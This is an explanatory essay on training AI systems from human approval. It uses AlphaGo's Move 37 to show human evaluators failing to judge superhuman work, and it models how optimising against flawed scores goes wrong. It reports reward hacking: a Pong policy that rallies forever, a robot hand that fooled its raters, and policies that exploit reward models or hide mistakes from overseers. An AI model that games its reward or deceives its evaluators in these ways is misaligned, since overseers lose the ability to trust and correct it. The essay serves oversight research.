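# Learning from human approval when humans cannot judge the work: the case of AlphaGo's moves

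## What does it mean to train an AI on human approval?

Training an AI system on human approval means having a person, called the evaluator or overseer, rate how good its behaviour looks, and then making highly rated behaviour more common. This is useful because many tasks have no formula for success, yet people can often recognise a good result. The method goes wrong when the best action looks like a bad one, as Move 37 did to the Go professionals who watched the program AlphaGo play it.

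The method belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a number called the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the idea with a thermostat that reads the room temperature and can switch a heater on or off. The rule it uses to choose is called its policy. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, training strengthens the choices that led to reward, until the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The thermostat learns this rule from a reward that a person had to specify.

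In larger systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $r$ the reward, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Switching on the heater in a freezing room earns no immediate reward, but it is still the right action because it increases the sum by bringing the room into range later.

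### Imitation, approval and outcome

Suppose a caretaker has run the heating by hand for years. An engineer could record when the caretaker flips the switch and train the thermostat to do the same. This method, called imitation, needs no reward, but it requires someone who can already do the job, and it doesn't train the system to do better than that person.

The caretaker could instead watch the thermostat and score each flip of the switch by how sensible it looks, before the room has had time to warm or cool. That score is an approval reward. An outcome reward is based on the later thermometer reading, regardless of the caretaker's opinion.

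Approval and outcome usually agree, but they can differ. Suppose the radiators stay hot for twenty minutes after the heater goes off, so the best policy is to switch it off at 67°F and let the room warm up to 70°F. A caretaker who has never noticed this will mark the early switch-off as a mistake. Training on those marks will remove the behavior, while training on the thermometer readings will keep it. However, outcome rewards require that someone can measure the result and wait for it, which is easy for a thermostat but not for much of what people want from AI.

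### Arthur and Hugh

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described approval training in its purest form in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the website Arbital. It has two characters, a human called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. Before each action, Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give to every available action if he considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating:

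$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Hugh's considered rating of } a\right]$$

Hugh rarely has to rate anything in person, because Arthur works from a prediction. One Hugh can therefore oversee many Arthurs.

Christiano offered this as an alternative to agents that pursue goals. Someone has to specify a goal in advance, and an agent that competently pursues a slightly wrong goal ends up working against its users and has a motive to hide the problem. Arthur doesn't need a goal specified in advance. In a situation nobody foresaw, he does what Hugh would rate highest, so Hugh can wait until the situation arises to decide what he wants. Mistakes should also be milder. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, the Arbital essay predicts that Arthur will be lackadaisical rather than hostile, and Hugh can notice and correct the problem. Christiano added that Hugh will not notice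 if he has approved of actions that hide the mistake, which is a large exception if Hugh does not understand the actions he is approving.

Even a knowledgeable Hugh has to rate carefully. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive over a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano's solution is for Hugh's ratings to reflect the stakes. For illustration, let a safe crossing earn 1, a needless detour 0.9, and driving onto a bridge that will collapse −1,000. Crossing now has an expected rating of about −9, so Arthur takes the detour.

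The scheme has an obvious drawback, which Christiano stated at the outset. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker judge limits how well Arthur can perform. In chess, Arthur will play the moves Hugh thinks are good rather than the ones that actually are, which are the ones Arthur should play.

Christiano replied that the Hugh whose rating Arthur predicts can think for far longer than a real player could, with help from computers, assistants and hindsight. Hugh might also rate each choice about which line of play to examine next, instead of rating the final chess move. If Arthur makes billions of such choices, and Hugh would approve of each one after careful thought, Arthur could play much better than Hugh. Christiano described himself as cautiously optimistic, but left open whether this is enough to make Arthur as useful as a goal-directed agent,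 or whether Hugh would have to be extraordinarily capable.

### Clips, choices and a reward model

Arthur was a thought experiment. In practice, reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, and no one can score all of it. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind addressed this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They collected a small number of human judgements and trained a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model can then score as much behaviour as the training needs.

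Their system trained a policy in a video game or a robot simulation. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the reward that the model predicted. Occasionally, the system showed a person two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person chose the better clip, called it a tie, or said that the two couldn't be compared, in which case the system discarded the pair. The system added the other judgments to the reward model's training data and used the updated model to keep training the policy. These steps ran in parallel, so people were always judging recent behaviour.

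A choice between two clips is not yet a reward. To get from one to the other, the researchers assumed that people tend to choose the clip with the higher total reward, and do so more reliably as the gap grows. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the reward model's predictions summed over each clip. Then

$$P(\text{person prefers clip 1}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical tool from the 1950s for turning paired comparisons into scores. The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals: it is 50% for no difference, 73% for a difference of 1, and 95% for a difference of 3. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until it gives high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.05 if the model gave the chosen clip 95%,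 and about 3 if the model gave it 5%. The team also allowed for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random one time in ten, which keeps the prediction from ever going above 95%.

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them because people were much more consistent when comparing. They used short clips as a compromise, since longer ones taught the model more per clip but less per frame. *PAWS* (2026), a method in the same family, still uses short segments, on the grounds that reliable preferences over long stretches of behaviour are hard to get.

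The 2017 system differed somewhat from Arthur, which judges each action by its own expected rating. The 2017 policy maximised the sum of predicted rewards over time, so it could accept a moment that looked poor to reach moments that looked better. The approval also partly reflected results, because each clip showed a second or two of what an action led to, though not how the game ended.

The first tests used tasks that already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the system and used to measure its progress. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In the racing game Enduro, the human-trained system beat the same kind of algorithm trained on the game's own score, because people gave credit for any progress towards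 overtaking, while the score only counted cars already passed. In Q\*bert, the system never got beyond the first level, and the researchers suspected that short clips of the game are confusing to judge. Their guess fits what one would expect, that the method does well where raters can see what is going on.

In the best-known result, the team taught a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips without starting from a reward function. Nobody could demonstrate the trick, since no human has Hopper's body or can work its joints by hand. Instead, members of the team watched pairs of clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of human time, Hopper could flip, land upright and do it again. The policy had meanwhile gone through about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*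 (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick, using quantities such as backward rotation and height. It worked, but the flip was clumsier. The result shows that someone can teach a backflip without being able to perform it in that body or define it in code, but a single demonstration, judged for elegance by the method's inventors, proves little about how well the method works in general.

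As hoped, an overseer in the experiments could correct mistakes, as long as they kept judging new clips. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) noted in *Learning through human feedback* that this lets a person catch bad behaviour as it appears. When the judging stopped early, the policy reached situations that no one had rated, and the reward model's predictions became unreliable. In Pong the predictions were too high, and the policy learned to hit the ball back and forth for ever instead of trying to win the point. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it.

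### From backflips to chatbots

Training a policy against a reward model fitted to human judgements is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its inventors had language models in mind from early on. In a retrospective, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls a language prototype in mid-2017 that did not look promising enough to scale up, and a first completed project in 2019. OpenAI released InstructGPT in 2022, followed by ChatGPT. For language models, raters compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips, and the reward model scores each answer as a whole. Training usually adds a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimized too hard against it will exploit its errors.

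By 2026 RLHF is one of several training stages. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports using crowd workers for "preference selection", and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among its training material. AI models now supply some of the judgements as well, though Lambert says the proportion is unknown for the latest systems. Some developers collect no judgements of their own. For example, the open recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes every reward in its RLHF stage from a ready-made reward model. For reasoning and for agents that carry out long tasks, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes outcome rewards as the dominant approach, in which a program checks whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests. Developers still use approval for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, helpfulness or good judgement. *What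 Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, identifies a known weakness of this method, which is that the judge is itself a model that a policy can exploit.

### Judging what one cannot do

Imitating people gives a system no clear way to outdo them, but learning from their approval does, because judging work is often easier than doing it. According to Lambert, a core intuition for why preference data works so well is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing the good one.

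The policy improves through repetition. It produces varied attempts, a person picks the better of two clips, and training makes the better kind of attempt more common, so the next pair starts from a higher level. The person doesn't need to picture the finished skill, and neither clip has to be good in absolute terms. Hundreds of these small choices took Hopper from flailing to backflips. In Enduro, they led to what Leike and colleagues describe as superhuman results, and the raters did not need to be expert drivers.

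This also makes Christiano's limit less severe than it first sounds. Arthur is limited by how well Hugh can judge, with all the time and help he can get, and a person may be able to judge work well beyond what they could do themselves, though only up to a point.

Training on human approval therefore depends on raters usually being able to tell better from worse. If raters pick the better clip only 70% of the time and their errors are random, the Bradley–Terry formula still gives that clip the higher reward, by about 0.85, and more comparisons make the estimate more precise. But if raters consistently err, picking the worse clip 70% of the time because it looks better to them, the formula gives the worse clip the higher reward by the same margin. More comparisons then make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

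The people who built the method knew this. OpenAI wrote in 2017 that its algorithm could do only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct, and reported that a simulated robot hand had fooled its raters. Christiano's retrospective puts the difficulty of evaluating consequences first among the reasons simple versions of the approach might fail. It also calls for work on tasks where overseers cannot easily judge the results and no other feedback is available. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep human supervision accurate as tasks grow too large or too hard to check directly. Some help the evaluator judge, for instance with AI assistants, while others try to get a system to apply what it learns on tasks people can judge to tasks they cannot.

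## How did Go experts judge AlphaGo's Move 37?

Most of the experts who watched Move 37 could not tell whether it was good, and some at first took it for a slip. AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, played the move in Seoul on 10 March 2016. The game was the second of five against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one. Analysis with later programs has confirmed that the move was sound, though it mattered less to the result than its fame suggests.

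### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones do not move, but a player can capture a group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In Seoul, White received 7.5 extra points to make up for moving second.

Territory means empty points that a player has safely surrounded. Surrounding them takes fewer stones near the edge of the board, because the edge forms part of the boundary. Influence is harder to measure. It comes from stones that face the open centre, which surround nothing yet but help in later fights. Players spend much of the opening trading one for the other, and how much of each they get depends on how far their stones are from the edge, counted in lines. A row of stones on the third line encloses two points per stone between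 itself and the edge, while a row on the fourth line encloses three.

A shoulder hit offers such a trade. A player places a stone diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side nearer the centre. The opponent usually extends along the edge and takes territory, and the attacker gets a wall facing the middle. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, said that Go players learn from a young age to play a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line. Lee had just put a stone on the fourth line at the right side of the board, so AlphaGo's shoulder hit landed on the fifth. By the usual reckoning, this let Lee take three points per stone along the edge, too much to give away for influence.

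A blog post from the following day, *stonefight at the goke corral* (2016), describes the stone's influence towards the centre and the top of the board. Lee could have built a wall down the right side, but he felt he had to defend the top. By the endgame, his border on the right was two lines closer to the edge than that wall would have been.

### First reactions

Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank, 9 dan, was commentating live in English. He put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently thinking he had the wrong point. The next day, he told the American Go E-Journal that the move "really took me by surprise". Silver recalls that other players suspected that the operator who placed AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo, said "It's not a human move", according to a *Wired*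 report that Snell (2016) quotes in *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go*. According to the same report, the commentators could not begin to evaluate the move. An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, called it "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit" and thought Lee's answer was exquisite.

The people who had built AlphaGo were no better able to judge the move. Lucas Baker, who knew both Go and the program well, was explaining the match to colleagues in DeepMind's London office. One of them, Marc Lanctot, told Dharna and colleagues that Baker was surprised and said he would not expect the move in a human game. The group spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be.

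Most of these accounts describe confusion, and few describe confidence that the move was bad. Silver gave the clearest report that players thought it was a mistake, in an interview four years later. Still, anyone who had to score the move on the spot would have had little to judge it by except the rule it broke.

Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply to Move 37. After resigning, he said that he was speechless and had never felt ahead, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). He later said that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine calculating probabilities, but that the move convinced him it was creative, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page.

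Other professionals also changed their minds quickly. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), Google's log of the match, reports that three days after Move 37 the Korean commentator Song Taegon said people were rethinking moves they had considered bad. Ke Jie, then the world's top player, went further after losing 3–0 to a newer version in 2017, saying that no human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go" (quoted in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*). Silver says the fifth-line shoulder hit is now part of Go knowledge.

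Experts probably came to see Move 37 as a good move in large part because AlphaGo won, but a win is weak evidence about one move out of 211. Redmond thought Lee had a good chance until the middle game, then fell behind after playing a few slack moves. The *stonefight* post cites an expert commentary in which Lee was judged to be ahead for several stretches after Move 37.

Stronger evidence comes from KataGo, a later open-source program that plays far better than any human. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo recommends one preliminary exchange and then the same move. Modern programs also find that Move 37 hardly changed the winning chances, that other moves were about as good, and that Lee's reply was correct. The experts had failed to recognise a good move, but the move did not win the game by itself.

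### How AlphaGo arrived at the move

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search through possible continuations. DeepMind first trained one of them, the policy network, to imitate strong amateurs, using about 30 million positions from 160,000 games they had played on an internet server. Given a position, the network assigned a probability to every legal move, higher for moves a strong player would be likely to choose.

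DeepMind then improved a copy of this network through self-play. As *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* explains, the copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training used an outcome reward, so the moves it had chosen became more likely after a win and less likely after a loss, and nobody scored individual moves. The self-play games also supplied the training data for the second network, the value network, which predicted the winner from a given position.

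During a match, AlphaGo used these networks to guide a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It explored thousands of possible lines of play, adding to a growing tree of positions. At each position $s$ in the tree, it followed the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average result so far of the lines that begin with that move, and $P$ is the probability that the imitation network gives the move. $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the position, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, and $c$ is a constant. At the end of each line, AlphaGo estimated the result with the value network and a fast simulated game, and used that estimate to update $Q$. When time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often.

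The second term is a bonus that sends the search to humanlike moves first but shrinks for each move as it is tried more. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 30% and another 0.01%. After 2,999 tries of the first move, its share of the bonus has fallen to 0.3/3,000, or 0.0001, the same as the second move's share before any tries. At that point, the search gives the two moves about the same priority if their estimated results are similar. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis said AlphaGo could evaluate 10,000 positions per second, so it could look well beyond the obvious candidates.

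Redmond heard from the programmers that this is roughly what happened. One of them checked the program's files and found that Move 37 had started with a probability of about one in ten thousand. The move was at the edge of the search, and AlphaGo promoted it after analysing the variations. Redmond added that he still didn't really understand the mechanics.

People often misread the programmers' famous figure. Google described it in March 2016 as the chance that a human would play the move. In the formula, it is $P$, the imitation network's estimate of how likely a strong player was to choose the move. It measures how unusual the move was by human standards, not how good it was. The estimate is also rough, because the network was trained on human games, which contain few moves this unusual. A recent KataGo network, which learned from self-play, gives the same move a probability of about 25%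 before any search.

AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances also differed from expert opinion. Hassabis said after the game that the estimate had been high from the midway point, while the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. Although the team could see AlphaGo's estimates, the British Go Association quotes him as saying that the team was not that confident towards the end, because the commentators kept changing their minds.

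### Strange moves that were mistakes

Move 167 in the same game seems to be a reason to trust AlphaGo's odd moves, though not enough reason to trust them all. Commentators thought it looked like a blatant mistake because it seemed to give Lee a fighting chance. But AlphaGo was trained to win by any margin, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by twenty. An Younggil suggested that a slack-looking move from AlphaGo might really be a declaration of victory.

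The fourth game showed the danger of that reading. AlphaGo, playing Black, had built a large framework in the centre, and commentators had begun to think Lee would lose. At move 78, Lee wedged a stone into the middle of it. Gu Li, another 9-dan professional, called it a "divine move" and said he had not expected it. AlphaGo had not predicted it either. Google gives the probability of a human playing it as one in ten thousand, the same as for Move 37.

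AlphaGo's reply at move 79 was a mistake, but the program still put its winning chances at about 70%. Its estimate collapsed only around move 87. AlphaGo then played a run of very bad moves, up to move 101, and resigned after move 180. The British Go Association's report mentions strange moves late in the game that seemed designed to test Lee and only lost points.

David Ormerod, a Go writer who analysed the match, suspected that AlphaGo failed to prepare for move 78 in game four because of a known weakness of tree search. To save time, the search neglects moves that seem unlikely, so it can miss a line that turns out to matter. If he was right, AlphaGo missed move 78 partly because it rated the move unlikely. It had also rated Move 37 unlikely in game two, but the search still found that it was a good move.

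AlphaGo's Move 37 and its moves after 87 all looked wrong to professionals, but only the later moves were mistakes. Observers therefore could not tell insight from error by a move's strangeness alone. AlphaGo's own confidence wasn't a reliable guide either, since it was still high when the program made its decisive mistake.

Experts also overrated a move by a human player. On the day of game four, Redmond called Lee Sedol's move 78 "really brilliant". By the next day, after a night of analysis with help from the DeepMind team, he was convinced that it "didn't actually work", as Garlock (2016) reports in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*. The move had won the game because AlphaGo answered it badly.

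By game five, Move 37 had made some observers more generous towards AlphaGo's strange moves. AlphaGo made an odd choice early in the game, and Google wrote in its log that it looked like a mistake but "could have been a creative and effective new move". Redmond compared it to the error in game four. The British Go Association called it a clear mistake and Hassabis called it a bad one, though Redmond estimated that it lost only about five points. An evaluator who learns from Move 37 to give strange moves the benefit of the doubt will reject fewer good moves but approve more bad ones.

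### What professionals learned from the programs

Experts might do better with practice. Strong Go programs became widely available in 2017, and professionals began to study with them. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how professionals' play changed, using more than 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021.

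For every move, KataGo chose its own best move in the same position and estimated the winning chances after each. The researchers defined decision quality as

$$100 - (\text{win rate after KataGo's move} - \text{win rate after the player's move})$$

with both rates in percentage points. If KataGo's choice wins 52% of the time and the player's wins 49%, the player scores 97. The team measured novelty separately, by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the data. The sooner that move came, the more novel the game.

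The quality of players' decisions changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then rose sharply. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before strong programs arrived, a novel move scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.09 points, because ordinary moves had improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11. Professionals before 2016 therefore had some reason to distrust unfamiliar moves, since the ones they tried were on average worse. Their suspicion of Move 37 came from this rule of thumb, which had worked reasonably well for human play.

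Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which point 99% of games had left every recorded sequence, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. When the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record, so that copied ideas would no longer count as new, the rise in novelty hardly changed.

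Human players probably did copy some moves from Go programs. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a steep rise since 2017 in how often human players choose the same move as a Go program, and proposes that people copy the program's solutions and keep them. But memorisation alone does not explain players' better moves in positions nobody had seen before.

The study by Shin and colleagues is observational, and they leave open whether greater novelty caused the better play. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that gives firmer evidence that Go programs themselves helped players improve. Players serving in the Korean army had no access to the programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. This suggests that AlphaGo's existence alone was not enough, and that players needed a program that could give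 them feedback on each move.

The study is limited by its use of KataGo to grade moves. Players who had trained with similar programs would score higher for choosing moves that KataGo rates highly, including any it rates wrongly, and even very strong Go programs misjudge some positions. The study also measured how well professionals chose their own moves, which is related to judging a stronger player's surprising move but doesn't test that skill directly.

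### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said in a 2023 talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, that people may be able to explain Move 37 in retrospect, with pages of detail, but don't quite know how to generalise from it. An evaluator who comes to understand one surprising move may be no better at judging the next one.

Kim and her co-authors tried to teach something more general, using chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. They represented each idea, or concept, as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it considered worse, and solved

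$$\min_{v}\ \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activity at step $t$ of the chosen line, $z_t^{-}$ is its activity in a worse line, and $v$ is the concept. The constraint requires the concept to be at least as strongly present in the chosen line as in the worse one. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries pushes most of them to zero, so the concept contains little irrelevant information.

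This produced many candidate concepts, most of them useless for teaching. The researchers first tried each concept on an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in the relevant positions. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped this weaker version with new positions. That stage, including the search for a suitable earlier version, eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. A second test removed 27.1% of the rest, because they fitted patterns in human games at least as well as patterns in AlphaZero's.

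Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked through puzzles based on the surviving concepts. In the first phase, they chose moves without help. In the second, they saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, without an explanation or a name for the concept. In the third, they worked on new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

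| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Before teaching, some of the best chess players in the world together agreed with AlphaZero on 13 out of 52 positions, which the researchers had selected to be unlike human chess. After teaching, they agreed on 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

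In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, where it helped to control the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, where a black pawn could immediately drive it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly wasted move was useful because the pawn's advance weakened the black king and let White sacrifice the queen several moves later for a lasting advantage. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would have lost. Grandmasters called ideas of this kind clever but "not natural".

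Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept. The sample was tiny, no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The second phase may also have taught the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. That would raise their scores, since every puzzle had a counterintuitive answer, even if they had not learned to tell a good strange move from a bad one. The test contained no mistakes by AlphaZero for them to catch.

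Both studies suggest that experts can learn some of what a stronger program has found, once they can see its choices and practise against its answers. Neither study put professionals in Redmond's position on 10 March 2016, when he had to judge an unfamiliar move without a stronger program to consult. A wide gap between humans and programs also remains after years of such practice. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human Go player has passed an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings, and this difference, taken at face value, means that the best human would win about one game in 1,600.

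## What would AlphaGo have learned if experts had scored its moves?

AlphaGo would probably have learned to play moves that experts like. Most of those moves are good, so it might have become a strong player. But it would have stopped playing moves like Move 37, and a thorough search would also have led it to bad moves that look good to experts.

Several researchers use AlphaGo to make this point. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes Move 37 as a move no human would have recommended, and contrasts it with the degenerate solutions that learning systems also find, such as exploiting a bug in a simulator. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) says that a human overseer could not have predicted how advantageous the move was. The 2018 paper also says that the move completely turned the game. Later analysis does not support that claim, but the argument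 needs only a sound move that experts could not recognise as sound.

*RLHF is just barely RL*, by the AI researcher Karpathy (2024), comes closest to describing the whole experiment. Human labellers would look at two board positions and say which they liked better. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, a reward model would be trained to imitate this "vibe check", and AlphaGo would learn to reach positions that the model scored highly. Karpathy expects this to fail for two reasons. The labellers could misjudge who was winning. Worse, AlphaGo would soon learn to reach odd positions, unlike any the labellers had seen, that the reward model happened to score very highly.

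### Replacing the result with a score

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, give the rule by which the real AlphaGo's policy network learned from the results of self-play. With $z$ equal to +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, training changed the network's parameters $\rho$ after each move $a_t$ in position $s_t$ by an amount

$$\Delta\rho \;\propto\; z\,\frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}$$

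The derivative is the direction that makes the move more likely. Training follows it for every move in a won game and reverses it for every move in a lost one, so it also reinforces the winner's bad moves and discourages the loser's good ones. These mistakes average out over many games, and moves that help to win become more likely.

The thought experiment keeps the networks and the search but replaces the game's outcome, $z$, with an expert's score for each move, given as soon as it is played. The value network then predicts this score instead of the winner, and nothing in the system refers to winning any more.

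One expert could not score all the moves that a system like AlphaGo plays in training. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's 2017 successor, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days of training. At 200 moves a game and ten seconds a score, one expert would need about 310 years of nonstop work to score every move. A reward model trained to predict the expert's scores would therefore do most of the scoring, and it would add its own errors to the expert's.

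If the experts' scores are all positive and AlphaGo maximises their total, it can raise that total by making the game longer, much as the Pong player learned to rally for ever. AlphaGo can avoid this problem by choosing each move for that move's score alone. It then uses its search to find more candidate moves.

### Four invented moves

Suppose AlphaGo is considering four moves. The numbers are invented. A move's true winning chance is the share of games AlphaGo would win after playing it and continuing at its own strength.

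| Move | True winning chance | Expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Solid | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Strange but strong | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Attractive blunder | 0.40 | 0.58 |

Training on results favours the strange move, which wins most often. Training on the expert's scores favours the blunder, which wins least often.

The expert made two errors. Scoring the strange move at 0.35 is a false rejection, meaning a low score for a good action. Scoring the blunder at 0.58 is a false approval, meaning a high score for a bad one. If the blunder were not available, AlphaGo would play the solid move, and the false rejection would lower its chance of winning by 6 percentage points. The false approval lowers it by another 14, because AlphaGo plays the blunder instead of the solid move.

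The expert judges the two familiar moves well, scoring both within 0.02 of the truth and in the right order. Across all four moves, the average error is only −0.01 because the large errors nearly cancel, so someone who checked only the average would conclude that the expert was reliable.

False rejections also tend to be harder to discover than false approvals, because training makes the strange move rarer and the expert has fewer chances to see where it leads. A false approval makes the blunder more common, so people have more chances to notice that it loses, provided they look at the results.

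The expert's low score for the strange move might even be reasonable. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people's preferences depend partly on what they believe the system can do. A stone that builds influence is more useful to a player who knows how to use it fifty moves later. If the expert imagines a human playing on from the strange move, 0.35 could be an accurate estimate of that human's chance of winning and still be a false rejection when AlphaGo plays on.

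### What a harder search does

Suppose a brief search finds only the ordinary and solid moves. The solid move then scores highest on both approval and results, and it wins 54% of the time. A longer search also finds the strange move and the blunder. A system trained on results then chooses the strange move and wins 60% of the time, while one trained on approval chooses the blunder and wins 40%. Both systems chose a move that scored higher than the solid move, but the approval score doesn't measure how often a move wins.

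This example has only four moves, with errors chosen to cause trouble. A more neutral model starts from an expert whose errors have nothing to do with how good a move is. Let each move have a true value $V$, and let the expert's score be

$$U = V + X$$

where $X$ is the error. Both are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. AlphaGo looks at $n$ moves and plays the one with the highest score.

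The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen move scores about 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18. Value and error have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of that score, and the move's true value is about 1.09.

| Moves considered | Score of the chosen move | Its true value | True value of the best move |
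|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Searching more moves still helps here, because the true value of the chosen move keeps rising. But the overestimate also grows, from 1.09 with ten moves to 2.29 with a thousand. This happens even if the expert isn't biased towards high scores, because the move with the highest score tends to be one that the expert has overrated.

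Choosing by approval did much more harm among the four invented moves because the expert's errors there depended on the moves' value. The expert underrated the best move the most and overrated the worst move the most. As a result, the expert's choice won 40% of the time, while a random move would have won 51.5%. When errors are independent of value, choosing by score is never worse on average than choosing at random.

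### When large errors are common

How much a search gains depends on how rare very large errors are. They are very rare if errors follow a normal distribution. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an online essay on optimising flawed measures, notes that in such a distribution, fewer than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above the mean are at least five above it. A move with a very high score therefore most likely combines a fairly high value with a fairly large error.

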